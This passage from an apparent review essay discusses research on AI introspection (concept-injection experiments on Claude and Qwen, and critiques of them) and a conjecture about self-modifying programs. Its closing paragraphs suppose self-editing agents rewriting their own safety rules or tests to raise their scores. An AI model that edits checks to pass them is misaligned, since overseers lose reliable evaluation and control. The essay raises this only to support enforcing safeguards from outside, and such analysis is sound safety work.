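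Hibbard also proposes a way around the Löbian obstacle. If the universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits, an agent needs to reason only about finitely many possibilities, and a theory of finitely many things can be both consistent and complete. The mathematics is correct, but an agent inside the universe can't check all the possible states of 10^120 bits, just as an eight-bit machine has no room for the tester that decides whether it will halt. Hibbard thinks that inaccurate models and limited memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents.

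### Can language models predict their own answers?

Language models have predictive self-models too, though nobody programmed these self-models explicitly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Ferrando and colleagues found activations inside a model that differ depending on whether the model has information about the person or thing in a question. Changing these activations changed how often the model made up facts, so the activations help control how it answers.

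A harder test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers, using the same kind of examples. The first model did better, which suggests that it used information the second didn't have. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on judgements about language and found no such advantage, because a model's reports about its judgements matched similar models' judgements about as well as they matched its own.

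Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the result of Binder and colleagues is consistent with a model that simulates its own processing. Such a simulation needn't lead to a regress. Suppose we ask a model, "If someone asked you for the capital of France, what would the second letter of your answer be?" The model can work out the answer "Paris" internally and report the letter *a*. The imagined question doesn't itself ask for a prediction, so the simulation ends after one level.

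### Do models notice changes to their own activations?

It is hard to test a self-report by conversation alone. A model trained on human writing can produce convincing remarks about its inner life whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by changing the activations of Claude models and checking whether their reports changed too. (Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.)

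Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, but not all, he added a word's pattern to the activations while the model answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, did so before mentioning the word in passing, and gave a coherent answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. (With so few trials, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%, since there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.)

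The model failed most of the time, often denying that it detected anything. Once, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything while remarking that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made it ramble about the concept. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

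An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the injections didn't produce more yes answers. In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" as if it were the model's answer. When asked about it, the model said the answer was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activations, and doesn't rely only on whether the word fits the conversation.

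Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar ability in Qwen-32B, a smaller model. They injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and asked the model about it afterwards. The model detected 0.3% of the injections. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. Signs of detection were present in the middle layers but weakened towards the output, so a model may deny an injection even when its activations contain signs of it.

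Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also measured how much information the answers contained about which of nine concepts they had injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes about 3.17 bits. The answers contained 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, about a third of what is needed. So they gave some information about the concept, but often not enough to identify it.

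Critics accept that an injection changes what models report, but dispute what the models detect. According to Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models can tell that something is unusual but can't identify the concept. Lindsey's 20% success rate doesn't rule this out, even though the successes include the right name. A model might first notice that something is odd, without knowing what, and then name the right concept because the injection pushes it towards that word.

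In Lindsey's trials, something unusual was happening exactly when someone had altered the model's activations, so the results couldn't show which of the two the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they steered a model towards a concept through the text alone, without altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported that their activations had been altered in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two cases apart. This is good evidence that those four models detect oddity in general. It is weaker evidence about Opus 4.1, which researchers outside Anthropic can't test in this way.

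Singh and colleagues' other criticism is more damaging. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. They took its success as a sign that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the words of the sentences. When they changed the grouping so that it no longer corresponded to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common group. The model had probably sorted the original sentences by meaning.

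Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states *as* its own. They compare this with reflective programs such as those in 3-Lisp, which can obtain descriptions of the values they are using. They wouldn't call a program introspective for printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, even though the message would be accurate. Lindsey agrees that his experiments don't directly demonstrate such representations.

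The threshold program, judged by the same standard as the phone that dims its screen, has a little information about itself and uses it appropriately. The injection experiments show at least that much for some models, some of the time. They don't show that a model can describe its activations in general, let alone completely.

### Is there an introspection threshold?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that an AI system needs a much more complete self-model before it can keep improving itself. They start from von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build ones at least as complex as themselves. Their *introspection threshold conjecture* is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it begins with a program that can simulate, evaluate and rewrite its own text.

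They first use the recursion theorem to show that such programs exist. Let *g* be a transformation that simulates a program for at most *T* steps, scores the record of the run, and rewrites the program's text according to the score. The limit of *T* steps ensures that *g* always finishes. Rogers's version of the theorem then gives a program *ω* with

> run(*ω*, *x*) = run(*g*(*ω*), *x*) for every *x*.

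Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe *ω* as a program that evaluates and modifies itself. But the equation only requires *ω* to *behave like* its revised version. If *g* only added a comment, every program would satisfy the equation, including `print(5)`, which never examines itself. In their appendix, they instead define a self-improving program as one that *outputs* its revised version. Kleene's version of the theorem directly gives such a program. If *p* is the program that applies *g* to whatever text it receives, the matching *e* outputs *g*(*e*). So their claim that such programs exist is correct, but it needs a different equation.

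They next claim to prove that a program of this kind can turn into any other program in finitely many steps. As stated, this can't be right, because each program contains its own rule for producing the next one and so has only one possible future. If the rule is "return the text unchanged", the program stays the same forever. The proof works because it replaces the program's rule with one chosen to reach the target, so it shows only that a suitable rule exists for every target.

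The word "only" in the conjecture is harder to justify. The recursion theorem proves that certain programs exist, but not that every self-improving system must resemble them. To prove necessity, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang rely on a separate theorem about finite systems that aren't given their own text from outside and that can work out and make any edit to any part of themselves while leaving the rest unchanged.

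Their proof considers an edit that changes nothing. The new text then equals the old one, so they conclude that the system must be able to output its entire text. The system can't store a complete copy of that text, so it has to generate it as a quine does.

The argument's weak step is concluding that the system must output its text. A program can edit part of its own file in place and leave the rest alone, just as we can correct a word on page 90 of a book without copying out the other pages. The argument works if each version must write the next from scratch, but not all self-modification happens that way.

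The conditions also exclude the systems people have built. The Darwin Gödel Machine reads its program from a file supplied by the operating system. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that such a system doesn't need the quine-like structure, but they don't count its self-modification as autonomous. The conjecture is therefore partly a matter of definition. A quine also relies on an external interpreter, and it isn't obvious why relying on a file system should be so different.

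A program can also improve without being able to make every edit to itself. A chess program that stores the best move for each position it has analysed could keep improving for years without changing any of its other code. The theorem at most supports the claim that unlimited, unaided rewriting requires a self-description, and it doesn't establish a threshold below which improvement must stop.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write that their construction "does not, by itself, establish that current LLMs implement such a mechanism". They call the claim that today's models are below the threshold an assessment of the models' architecture, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem. Much of the support for that claim is observational. For example, models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse. But this could have other causes, such as the difficulty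 of recognising a better answer, and giving a model a complete list of its weights wouldn't obviously make that easier.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether the result will perform well enough. This is why their evaluator checks only a limited number of steps and the self-editing agents rely on tests.

They also conclude that no safety rule written into a program's text is secure, because some sequence of edits would remove it. This argument has the same gap as the earlier proof, since a program whose editing rule never changes the safety rule will keep it. Their advice to enforce safety rules from outside is still sensible, because few people could be sure that an editing rule would still leave the safety rule alone after many rounds of changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed the same principle with their hyperagents,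 keeping the tests out of the agents' reach partly so that no agent could raise its score by rewriting them.
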